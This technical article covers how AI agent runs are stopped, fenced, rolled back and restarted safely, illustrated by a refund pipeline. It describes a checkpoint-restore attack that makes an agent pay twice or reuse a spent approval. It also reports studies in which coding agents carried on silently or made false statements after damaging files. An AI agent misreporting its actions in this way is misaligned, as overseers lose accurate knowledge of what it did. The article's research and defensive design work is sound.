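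LlamaIndex's timeout result was clean, but Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found a report of a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. Another report described part of a LangGraph workflow that didn't stop when it received the cancellation error. These reports show that the problem occurs outside Khan's tests, but not how often.

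The last column covers runs that pause and later resume. Both versions of LangGraph restart the interrupted step from the beginning, so a payment made in that step before the pause goes out twice. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it. More generally, Khan found that pausing for a person's approval doesn't reliably hold back other actions running at the same time.

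### Temporal and heartbeats

One response would be to run the agent on a durable execution engine, which records each step so a workflow can survive a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal (server version 1.31.2), a widely used engine of this kind, with automatic retries turned off so they couldn't cause repeats.

Temporal handled resuming well. Khan shut down a worker and made a new one replay the workflow's entire history. The earlier effect still happened only once because the engine returned the recorded result without running the step again.

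How cancellation worked depended on the tool. Temporal calls a unit of outside work an activity, and it delivers a cancellation only when the activity sends a heartbeat. An activity that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. The same activity without heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had received the cancellation error. Activities could also commit effects after a timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the completion of one that had already timed out. Temporal documents both behaviours, so they aren't bugs, but a team that adopts it for reliable stops still has to add heartbeats to its activities. An activity that pays 80 refunds could send a heartbeat and check for a cancellation before each payment, and stop if it finds one.

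### A gate in front of every effect

Khan's remedy, called SoundGate, is a small separate program that a tool has to ask before it acts. The tool sends a run ID and a key that identifies the effect, such as "refund:3107", and goes ahead only if the gate releases it. In outline, the gate makes its checks in this order:

```
admit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if someone has cancelled the run:           refuse
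    if the gate has already released this key
        for this run:                           refuse as a duplicate
    if a person has rejected this key
        for this run:                           refuse
    if needs_approval:                          hold for a person
    otherwise:                                  record the release

and let the tool act
```

Cancellation takes precedence, so a leftover thread can't make a payment, no matter how late it tries. Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks, and it blocked every late effect the tests had found. Adding it to a Python tool took 22 lines of code.

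The gate also added little delay. In 20 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, it added a median of 1.1 ms to each write and a maximum of 3.3 ms, and it released all 20 legitimate writes. The tasks took about 37 seconds each with or without it. In separate load tests, a gate that saved each decision to disk before answering took a median of roughly 7 to 11 ms per decision. That adds less than a second in total to 80 refunds, a reasonable delay for a stop that survives a crash of the gate.

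This works only if every effect passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, it will keep making payments after a stop without raising an error. Khan therefore also tested operating system rules that let a tool's process reach only the gate on the network. A forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to act, which is annoying but visible. The network rules don't cover writes to a shared disk that another program acts on, such as the write to decisions.json. Khan covered those with separate restrictions on file access.

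A manager can also cancel the run after the gate approves a payment but before the worker sends it. Suppose the gate releases refund 3107, the worker freezes for 45 seconds, and the manager cancels the run during that time. When the worker resumes, it already has permission, so it sends the payment. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an effect it has released. To confirm a stop accurately, the shop would have to wait until it had a result for every released payment, or list the payments still without one. It could shorten the time between approval and payment by giving the payment provider's access key only to the gate and having the gate send the payments itself.

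The duplicate check applies only within one run, so after a restart the gate treats "refund:3107" in run 42 as a new effect even if run 41 has already paid it. The fence keeps run 41 out, but run 42 must get the record of whom run 41 paid from somewhere else.

If the gate is down, the tool has to refuse to act. Otherwise a gate crash would remove every stop the gate had recorded.

### What MCP and A2A promise

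Many agents call their tools over a protocol, so to stop a call they have to message a program that someone else may run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, treats cancellation as a request. According to *Cancellation* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July revision, a server that receives a request should stop the work, free its resources and send no response. It may ignore the request if it doesn't recognise the work, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

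The client should ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation. This is sensible for a search, but for a refund the protocol's rules leave the outcome unknown. The payment may have gone through just before the cancellation arrived, but the server is not supposed to report it, so the shop has to check the payment records.

Over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the connection on which it is waiting for the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A client that crashes therefore cancels its request almost automatically, but a brief network fault can also cancel a refund that nobody wanted to stop. When the client and server communicate through a local program's input and output, the client has to send an explicit message to cancel, which it can't do after a crash.

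Longer jobs use a separate mechanism, in which the server returns a task ID immediately and the client asks for the result later. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but need not stop the work, and the task may still end as "completed". The server also decides which calls become tasks, so a client that supports tasks must be ready to cancel both tasks and ordinary requests.

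The specification lets the client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. A payment program shouldn't do that, because it would lose the ID it needs to look up how the task ended. Even the status "cancelled" means only that the task didn't finish, so a task meant to pay 30 refunds could have paid 12.

The Model Context Protocol's software follows these rules. Its Ruby library, for example, doesn't force a long-running tool to end, so the tool has to check for cancellation itself.

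The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol guarantees even less about effects. According to Google's reference for the A2A cancel call, the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. The agent may still be sending payments to customers after the updates stop. Zhu and Wang likewise describe A2A's cancellation as an attempt rather than a guarantee.

Sending the cancellation is still worthwhile, because a server that acts on it saves money and often prevents the effect. But the shop can't treat the acknowledgement as confirmation that the run has stopped.

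### Stopped, not stopped or indeterminate

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, is meant to give the shop a confirmation it can rely on, even when a run has spread across several services. It first retires the run's authority in a central ledger, after which nobody can issue new permissions under that authority. The same ledger entry fixes the list of places where the run's effects could land and the list of its messages still in transit.

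Retiring the authority doesn't stop work that already has permission, so each place on the list then installs its own fence. The place rejects anything that arrives later under the old authority and gives a receipt for each relevant effect it accepted earlier. The shop's payment service, for example, would report which of run 41's refunds it accepted before installing the fence.

The protocol then accounts for every message individually, because accurate reports from each service can still miss one. For example, the review service may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends one last approval, and the payment service may report an empty inbox just before that approval arrives. Zhu and Wang require each message on the fixed list to have exactly one recorded end: a known destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it passed an enforced deadline.

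Finally, a verifier puts the evidence together and gives one of three answers:

- **Stopped** if every place has a fence and every permission, effect and message has an acceptable record.
- **Not stopped** if there is proof that something is still live, even if other evidence is missing.
- **Indeterminate** if nothing is known to be live but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

Neither of the last two answers becomes "stopped", however long the wait. This is stricter than the usual practice of assuming a job has ended when it hasn't replied for a while. For the shop, "indeterminate" should mean that run 42 doesn't touch the same refunds until somebody has checked the payment provider's records.

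Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, using a real worker process but a simulated target for its effects. In the most informative cases, the worker had scheduled its effect before anyone tried to stop it.

| What the controller did | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the authority but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
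| Retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Did both, then restarted the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| Did both while a second process held an old copy of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |

The work was the same each time, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the difference. Cancellation alone did not prevent the late effect, even when the worker had confirmed the cancellation, and neither did retiring the authority. The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and shared workers. All 17 cases came out as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separate checking program gave the same results. The program also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation.

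These tests check a design against its own rules on one machine, with no outside service, so they don't show that a payment provider could supply the evidence. Zhu and Wang prove that if a service offers neither a way to list its pending work nor a fence, no verifier can always give the right answer about it, so the sound answer is "indeterminate". A shop whose provider offers neither would get that answer for every run that paid anyone through it. The protocol also needs a complete list of places where effects can land, which is the same condition as Khan's and about as hard to meet in an old system.

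### A kill switch that left half a rule behind

A stop can take effect as intended and still break the program around it, as happened in the Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025. The company was raising the amount of each web request that its firewall could inspect, from 128 KB to 1 MB, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so engineers turned it off.

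The tool used a rule with the action "execute", which tells the firewall to run a second set of rules and collect the results. Cloudflare has a kill switch for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Engineers had used it several times and followed the standard procedure, but they had never applied it to an "execute" rule.

The switch made the firewall skip the second set of rules, as intended. But the record of the skipped rule still had "execute" as its action, so later code tried to store the results in a part of the record that only a completed rule creates. That part didn't exist, so the code raised an error, and the proxy returned an error page for nearly every request to the affected sites. The fault had been in the code for years. It affected customers who were still on the older proxy and used Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules.

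| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | The change starts to spread and the errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The label "execute" was an unusual kind of stale state because it described what the rule was supposed to do, and the later code ran as if the rule had done it. The same error could occur in the refund pipeline if an engineer switched off a fraud check but left "fraud check: yes" in each request's record. A payment job that reads the fraud score might crash, while one that checks only the label would pay the refund. A switched-off step should write its own result, such as "skipped", and every program that reads the record needs a rule for that value.

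Cloudflare notes that a language with strict type checking prevents this kind of error, and its newer proxy, written in Rust, didn't fail. Type checking forces a programmer to handle a missing result, but the programmer still has to choose whether the system fails open or closed.

The speed of the switch made the outage worse. Cloudflare was introducing the larger inspection size gradually, but it turned off the tool through a system that updates every server within seconds. An emergency stop needs that speed because a manager can't wait hours for a gradual release while the job pays the wrong customers. Turning off an idle testing tool wasn't an emergency, and trying the change on a few servers first would probably have exposed the fault. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had also made an incident worse by rolling back software.

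After the outage, Cloudflare said it would give rapid configuration changes the same health checks and quick rollback as its software releases. This was part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a programme it put ahead of all its other work (Cloudflare, 2025). A refund pipeline can take a similar approach to routine changes, such as retiring an old check, by applying them to a small share of requests first. The emergency stop stays immediate and only raises the minimum run number at the payment service.

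## Undoing effects and restarting the run

A fence stops Tuesday's run from paying anyone else, but it doesn't recover money that has already gone out. Suppose the agent paid each refund on approval and sent 24 payments before the model refused item 31. The connection dropped before the reply to the last payment, refund 3130, arrived. The shop knows that 23 customers have their money. It now has to find out whether the 24th does, correct any wrong payments, and restart the run without paying anyone twice.

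### When the reply never arrives

The program can ask the payment service whether refund 3130 went through, or it can guess. If it guesses, sending the refund again could pay the customer twice, assuming it went through could leave them with nothing, and trying to reverse it could take back money they never received. Trofimov and Novikov count a blind reversal as an error even if the payment turns out to have gone through, because the program acted without knowing. A reversal tool can avoid this error by looking up the original payment and acting only if it finds one.

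Asking the provider is the safest choice, but the answer "no such payment" can come too early. The request may still be in transit, or the provider's records may lag behind its payments, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. Suppose the provider guarantees to accept or reject every request within ten minutes and to list it within one more. If the program sent refund 3130 at 01:10, an answer of "not found" at 01:15 doesn't rule out the refund, but the same answer at 01:22 does. Without such a guarantee, a missing record can't rule out a payment, however long the program waits.

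Sending the payment again is also safe if the request carries the same key as before and the provider still stores that key. A provider that deletes keys after 24 hours would process a retry two nights later as a new payment.

If the provider offers neither a status query nor an idempotency key, a person has to check the bank statement. If the shop has to guess in the meantime, it is better to assume that a refund went through, because customers are more likely to report a missing refund than a duplicate one. It is better to repeat an action such as freezing a stolen card, since a second freeze changes nothing.

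### Eight ways to leave the outside world wrong

The three gambles come from a catalogue of eight anomalies that Trofimov and Novikov published in September 2026. The shop examples are new.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One intended action happens twice | A customer gets $100 |
| Missing effect | The workflow finishes without an effect it needed | The order says "refunded" but no money has moved |
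| Orphaned compensation | The program reverses an action without knowing whether it happened | The shop charges back a refund that never left |
| Residue | An effect outlives the workflow that produced it | The manager cancels the night's run, but 24 refunds stay paid |
| Premature effect | An effect goes out before the workflow has settled | An email promises a refund that the manager then rejects |
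| Contaminated work | Finished work relies on something the program later withdraws | A customer gets a courier's collection time from a booking that the agent then cancels |
| Conflicting effects | Separate runs change the same thing in no fixed order | One agent marks an order "refunded" while another marks it "exchanged" |
| Phantom | An outsider's reaction survives the reversal of the effect that caused it | A customer throws away the shoes after an approval email that the shop withdraws |

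When an agent overspent its travel budget on a flight and a hotel, the non-refundable flight it was left with was residue in this sense. A better way of reversing the bookings would not have helped, but a price check beforehand, or a reservation that expires unless someone confirms it, would have shown the total while both bookings could still be avoided.

Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the catalogue is complete, and they deliberately leave out some common mistakes. For example, none of the eight rows covers planning errors, such as an agent booking a flight to the wrong city.

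They also describe four limits on what a program can guarantee when its tools return no information about outcomes. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later.

- If a tool offers no way to settle an unknown outcome, no program can both finish the workflow and rule out duplicated, missing and wrongly reversed effects. Waiting avoids the errors but never finishes.
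- If separate runs make irreversible changes that conflict, no general method can repair the result. Something has to put the runs in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has acted on an effect, reversing the effect doesn't reverse the reaction.
- A program can't make irreversible effects on several services happen all together or not at all, because it may crash after the first. The services themselves would have to support a joint commit.

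### What tools reveal about themselves

These limits matter less if tools come with descriptions of their behavior. MCP lets a tool carry four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov collected these hints from 98,291 tools on 27 July 2026. The tools came from 4,838 servers in the official MCP registry, about half of the 9,234 remote servers the researchers tried to reach.

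About 74% of the tools had at least one hint set, but a single publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share falls to 53%.

The hints also lack the detail needed for recovery. None of them provides a key for repeating a call safely, a way to look up a call's outcome, or the name of a tool that reverses the call. The hint about destruction is meaningful only for tools that can change data, and 12.9% of all tools both can change data and set this hint. The census measures only what an agent can learn from the hints, since a tool may handle repeated calls safely without a hint that indicates this. For the refund pipeline, a developer therefore has to read the payment provider's documentation and write the recovery rules by hand.

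### Reversing what has been done

The standard method for undoing a long piece of work comes from *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. They split a long database transaction into short ones and paired each with another that cancels its effect. If a later step fails, the system runs the cancelling transactions for the completed steps, usually starting with the most recent.

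A compensation can itself time out, which adds a second unknown outcome to the first. Even when it succeeds, it may not undo every effect. Deleting a record doesn't retract a message already sent, and a shop that wants to recover a refund usually has to charge the customer's card or ask the customer to return the money.

Sagas suit programs whose steps are fixed in advance, but an agent picks its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles this by logging every tool call as it happens. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally reverses everything in the log. To reverse a call, it uses a tool that cancels the original, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It takes these pairs from the developer's settings or the tools' own descriptions, and if it finds none there, it queries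 a language model.

RAC was tested on two public sets of agent tasks, with added failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest of these, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the other two. Each system had three attempts.

| System | Clean result with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clean result with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LangGraph agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
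| The same agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but the last column suggests that a stronger model may not solve the problem. In most of these tests, RAC relied on the model to find the cancelling tools, so a developer who lists the pairs by hand may get better results. RAC did better on a simpler task with temporary machine breakdowns, finishing all three attempts with about 9,000 tokens each. SagaLLM finished one and used about 71,000.

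Two properties of RAC would be dangerous in the refund pipeline. If it finds no cancelling tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless actions such as printing a line don't raise errors, but RAC could then report a completed rollback while 24 refunds remain paid. If there is a cancelling tool, RAC reverses everything, so a failure at item 31 would take back 24 refunds that customers were entitled to. In the published pseudocode, the rollback also returns an error at the first compensation that fails, apparently without attempting the rest.

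### Holding effects back until the work is complete

An effect that hasn't happened yet doesn't need to be reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the program can delay or reverse them. Atomix carries out reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, at once and cancels them if the work aborts. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and transfers, and reports them to the agent as queued. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of effects, waits until no earlier work on the same booking or file can still arrive, and then releases the held effects. If the agent stops early, Atomix does not release them.

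One test tried to send 500 emails that should not have gone out. For each one, a tool had failed, a deadline had passed, or something else had invalidated the work.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| Atomix with email in the wrong category | 300 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Sagas did badly because nobody can unsend an email. Two older methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's result depends heavily on the labels, as the third row shows, because it can't hold an email that a developer has classed as reversible.

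Atomix's advantage was less clear in recovering from faults. Mohammadi and colleagues ran customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and injected faults into 30% of tool calls, a far higher rate than in a normal system. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for restarting from a checkpoint and between none and two for most alternatives. The main reason to use Atomix is therefore its handling of irreversible effects.

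In the refund pipeline, the result would depend on how much work the developer groups into one transaction. If the whole night is one transaction, the refusal at item 31 cancels all 24 held payments. If each refund is its own transaction, the 24 go out and the other requests wait. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only effects that have to succeed or fail together, so each independent refund would be its own transaction. The prototype runs in a single process and doesn't guarantee that each effect happens exactly once if that process crashes.

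*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also holds back changes to files. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, where it can see its own changes, and puts messages and other outside effects in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole and either applies everything or discards everything. Discarding a copy is much more reliable than repairing the original. Chen and colleagues scripted five tasks in which an agent makes a mistake and ran each three times.

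| Way of undoing the mistake | Leftover file differences (median) | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands leave new, untracked files behind. Adding a clean step removes them, but the combination still failed in the task where the mistake had changed a file's permissions.

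Cordon's rules for handling a crash are a useful model even for someone who never installs it. If the task had prepared its actions but executed none, Cordon aborts it automatically. If some commands had run, Cordon leaves the decision to a person, because it can't verify how far they got. If a message had already left the outbox, Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

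Chen and colleagues also built 45 workflows that end in a harmful effect. An ordinary agent carried out all 45, existing kinds of defence stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The team designed the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, which is what Cordon looks for, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other failures. The protection also slowed the average task from 26 seconds to 31 when a person had to approve each risky task.

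### Choosing the next step from evidence

Once the program releases a held payment, its reply can still get lost, as with any other payment. Zhu and colleagues study what to do when the outcome is unclear. Their controller keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. For refund 3130, the payment may have succeeded, may have failed, or may still be on its way. The controller can query, wait, write, compensate or hand the task to a person. It rejects any action that would do new harm, such as paying twice, in even one of those situations, however unlikely.

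In a simulation with 37 cases, stopping immediately completed 2 tasks. A planner that looked up to six steps ahead completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods, including fixed rules such as "query before you retry". The planner saved 4 of 192 units of simulated fees, but its decisions took 9.5 seconds in total, compared with 0.14 seconds for one of the rule sets. Based on these results, a team can reasonably use a short list of rules.

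Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, completed 9 of 58 cases when they had to work out the next step from the evidence alone. When the prompt included the planner's recommendation, they completed 30, and the number of times they wrongly declared the task complete fell from 218 to 76. The program checked every proposed action in both conditions, so the bad proposals did no harm.

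These results come from invented services whose possible behaviour the controller knew in full, including how later attempts might turn out. A real payment provider publishes much less about its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test whether simple rules would help the models as much as the planner did, although the tie at 28 makes that plausible. In the remaining nine simulated cases, every active method ended without a certified result and handed six of the cases to a person, so a recovery procedure needs to include someone who can take over.

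### A checkpoint that pays twice

Restarting from item 1 wastes 30 reviews, so many agent programs save checkpoints. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, finds that agent frameworks differ in whether they rerun finished work after a resume, so a developer has to check this before relying on a checkpoint. Even a perfect checkpoint restores only the program's own memory, not the bank's records.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring a checkpoint can defeat a common protection against double payments. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent generates a random reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. A service that Bob controls then returns a malformed receipt, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a new random reference. The bank therefore treats the request as a separate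 transfer and pays Bob another $500. Bob can repeat this, and each individual payment looks legitimate.

In tests using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and once in each of ten runs without a restore. The bank's duplicate check worked correctly throughout, but it depended on the agent sending exactly the same request again, which a language model rarely does when it rewrites a request.

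The refund pipeline can avoid this by having ordinary code, rather than the model, build the key from the request number, as in "refund:3130". Every attempt then gets the same key. This works for refunds because each request has a number before the agent starts. It is harder for a task such as "buy whatever we are short of", where the model decides what the actions are.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a permission that someone has already used. In a second scenario, an agent gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data and deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and points it at another customer. The agent still has the approval but no memory of using it. In both trials with a service that checked only the approval's signature, the second deletion went through. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every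 attempt. That list has to be stored outside the state that the checkpoint restores, or the rewind will erase it too.

Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose a program that logs every irreversible call and, after a restore, uses a second model to compare each new call with the log. If a new call means the same thing as a logged one, the program returns the earlier reply instead of repeating the call. If the recipient has changed, the program holds the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. They haven't built this part, and the second model could misjudge a call or refuse to read it. A fixed key is simpler and more reliable where one is possible.

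### Rolling back a step that others have used

A restore can do damage even if it repeats nothing. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, proposes times, and sends invitations for one of those times. The calendar data then turns out to have been out of date. The framework lets the assistant roll back the first step and rerun it, but the invitations have already gone out and may name a time that the corrected step would not propose.

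The same could happen with refunds. Suppose a bookkeeping step has already reported $1,200 in refunds to the accounts, and the shop then discovers that the review used last month's policy. Rerunning only the review would leave the accounts with refunds based on verdicts that no longer exist.

DART permits a partial rollback only if it can identify exactly which piece of work failed, no finished work has used that piece's output, and the rollback doesn't cross an effect that the developer has marked as irreversible. Yang and colleagues compared it with the checkpoints in a LangGraph-based system. In the scheduling task where other work already depended on the failed part, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint never succeeded, while DART succeeded after repeating a single step. Rerunning the whole task also worked, but took about 25 steps. Across 47 recoveries in five kinds of task, DART allowed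 35 and blocked 12, and an audit found no mistakes in either group. With only 35 allowed recoveries, the true rate of unsafe recoveries among those DART allows could still be as high as 8%.

When DART blocks a partial rollback, it reruns the whole task. Yang and colleagues call this "always safe but wasteful", but it can be unsafe when the task pays people. A full rerun of Tuesday's queue is safe only if the payment service recognises the 24 refunds it has already handled and does not repeat them. DART also depends on people to declare in advance what each step reads and produces. It covers only failures that raise a visible signal, so a refusal that arrives as an ordinary reply would first have to be converted into one.

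Neither study covers every way a restore can go wrong. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that research on resuming agents still lacks a comprehensive security analysis. *Always-On Agents*, which covers 435 works, calls rollback "the rarest capability" of agents that keep state.

### What else a restarted run inherits

An agent's saved conversation may end with a tool call and no result, because the run stopped before the result was saved. Model providers commonly reject such a conversation, so the program has to repair it before the agent can continue. If the call was a payment and the program deletes it, the agent has no record that the payment may have gone through. If the program marks the call as "failed", the agent will reasonably try again and may pay twice. An accurate entry would be "outcome unknown, do not retry", which the program should replace with the real result once the payment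 service supplies it.

A program creates a lock file to show that it is using something, and deletes the file when it finishes. If the program crashes, the file stays behind. For example, if Git crashes and leaves its index.lock file in place, later Git commands that need the lock stop with an error until someone removes it. Automatically deleting any lock older than ten minutes would keep the pipeline moving, but it would also delete the lock of a worker that has only frozen. It is safer to write the run ID into the lock and remove the lock only after fencing off that run.

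The files and the conversation may also no longer match after a rewind. Suppose a developer restores an earlier version of a program's source file but doesn't rewind the agent's conversation. The conversation still contains the agent's message that the fix is complete, so when the developer asks the agent to carry on, it may start the next task and leave the fault in place. If the developer rewinds only the conversation, the agent may try to make an edit that the file already contains. A restart should rewind both to the same point or make the agent reread the file before it does anything else.

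A recovery procedure has to check the files themselves because it can't rely on the agent's account of what it did. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. In 68% of the 152 cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it made false statements about the damage. Just after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use, but they do show that agents can fail to disclose damage or misreport it.

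The built-in undo functions also fail to reverse many changes. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues examined, three could undo only the edits made with their own editing tools, and one had no rollback at all. Shell commands, whose effects those four agents could not undo, caused 65% of the damage in the reports. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

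Their remedy resembles Cordon's. A modified file system keeps every change in a separate layer until the user accepts it, and takes snapshots that the agent can restore. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes because they had not reached the real files.

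### When a model should refuse

There is nothing to undo if the agent refuses before the first payment, but by item 31 it has made 24 payments and left an unknown outcome. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, therefore advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway. This advice is sensible when the dangers are visible in the instructions. If the shop asks an agent to pay refunds under a policy that looks illegal, for example, the agent can object before reading any requests.

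Care at the start is less useful when the harm appears only partway through. Suppose the agent notices at item 60 that 15 of the refunds it has paid went to the same bank account. No check at the start could have revealed this. Finishing the job for tidiness would probably send that account another ten refunds, or $500, while stopping would delay 40 customers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads a log, summarises it, and prepares a message for the team. Each step is normal, but the log contains a secret key, and the problem becomes clear only when the summary is about to leave the company.

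The harm done by stopping depends on where the agent stops. Stopping between two refunds does little harm, because no customer's refund depends on another's. But an agent that handles exchanges may cancel a customer's order before placing a new one, and if it stops between the two steps, the customer has neither order. It should normally finish the exchange or restore the old order before stopping, unless the next step is itself the harmful one. Developers can help by telling the model where it can safely stop and giving it a tool to report a concern, so that it doesn't have to choose between continuing without raising the concern and abandoning the task.

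This guidance doesn't apply to safety classifiers. A classifier can interrupt the model at any word, whether the agent is between two refunds or halfway through an exchange, so a pipeline has to handle a refusal at any point. The most effective step is to finish all the reviews before the first payment, as in the decision-file approach. A refusal at item 31 then delays some refunds but leaves no payment to reverse.

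### A recovery order for Tuesday's refunds

The agent in this example paid refunds as it went, which makes recovery harder for the shop. The order of the steps matters, because the agent could pay refund 3130 twice if the run restarts before step 4.

1. **Stop the old run.** Raise the minimum run number at the payment service. Switch off the 02:00 timer and any automatic retry.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the agent's log, conversation and files before anyone edits or restarts anything.
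3. **List the payments from the provider's records.** The agent's log shows what it tried to do, and the provider's records show what happened. They should agree on 23 refunds.
4. **Settle refund 3130.** Look it up by its key. If the provider has no record of it, wait until the provider's time limit has passed and look again, or resend it with the same key if the provider still remembers keys from that night. If neither is possible, give it to a person and leave it out of the restart.
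5. **Correct only the payments that were wrong.** A refusal at item 31 says nothing about items 1 to 30, so most nights there will be none. If the agent did pay someone in error, give the correction its own key, and treat a missing reply to it in the same way as in step 4.
6. **Clear what the old run left.** Remove its lock files, and mark its approvals as used so that no checkpoint can revive them.
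7. **Start a new run from item 32.** Give it a new run ID, a new conversation, and the list of settled requests from steps 3 and 4. Send item 31 to a person.
8. **Compare the totals.** The provider should show exactly one $50 payment for each approved request. If 80 of the 100 requests end up approved, that is $4,000. A total of $4,050 means that someone has received a refund twice or without approval, and the keys will show who.

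## Testing that a stop leaves nothing live

Recovering from a stop relies on code that rarely runs. The shop's review stops about twice a year, so six months might pass before anyone discovers that the payment service's fence was never switched on. The shop can find out sooner by deliberately stopping a copy of the pipeline with an old decision file in place and checking whether anything acts on the file.

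### Why error handling deserves the effort

The best-known evidence predates language models. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined 198 failures, drawn at random from the more serious user reports, in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software mishandled an explicit error that need not have been fatal. The same was true of 25% of the other 150 failures.

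Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler ignored the error, shut down the whole cluster unnecessarily, or contained an unfinished "TODO". Any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the mistake in another 23%. One unfinished handler left processes running after a rare restart of a central program. Jobs hung, and a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the processes.

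These percentages describe failures that got past the developers' tests. They don't show how often error handling goes wrong, because errors that the software handled well never became reports.

Recent studies of agent software support the older finding only in part. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks. The most common programming mistake was a missing case, at 12% of all bugs, and another 4% involved mishandled state or resources. In one bug in the framework AutoGen, state left over from earlier runs made later runs fail. Only 44% of the fixes came with a test. The study didn't rank bugs by severity, and its "missing case" group includes missing features, so it can't confirm the 92% figure.

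Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, studied 255 bugs that appear only when a model responds in a certain way and the program around it handles the response badly. In 108 of them, the agent produced a wrong result with no error or warning, while only 71 were crashes. In most of the catastrophic failures in the 2014 study, the software detected an error and then mishandled it, but an agent program may have no error to handle. A team building agents therefore has to test both its error handlers and the stops that trigger none of them, such as a refusal with status 200.

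### Building the 72 cases

Each test case combines an ending, a cut point and a starting state. The four endings are a refusal, a failure, an abort and an unknown outcome, and the tester can force each of them:

- **Refusal:** Replace the model with a small program that returns a saved refusal. Trying to provoke a real model is unreliable.
- **Failure:** Make the same program return a verdict that won't parse.
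- **Abort:** Kill the process with a signal it can't catch, so that it has no chance to tidy up.
- **Unknown outcome:** Let a request through and drop the reply.

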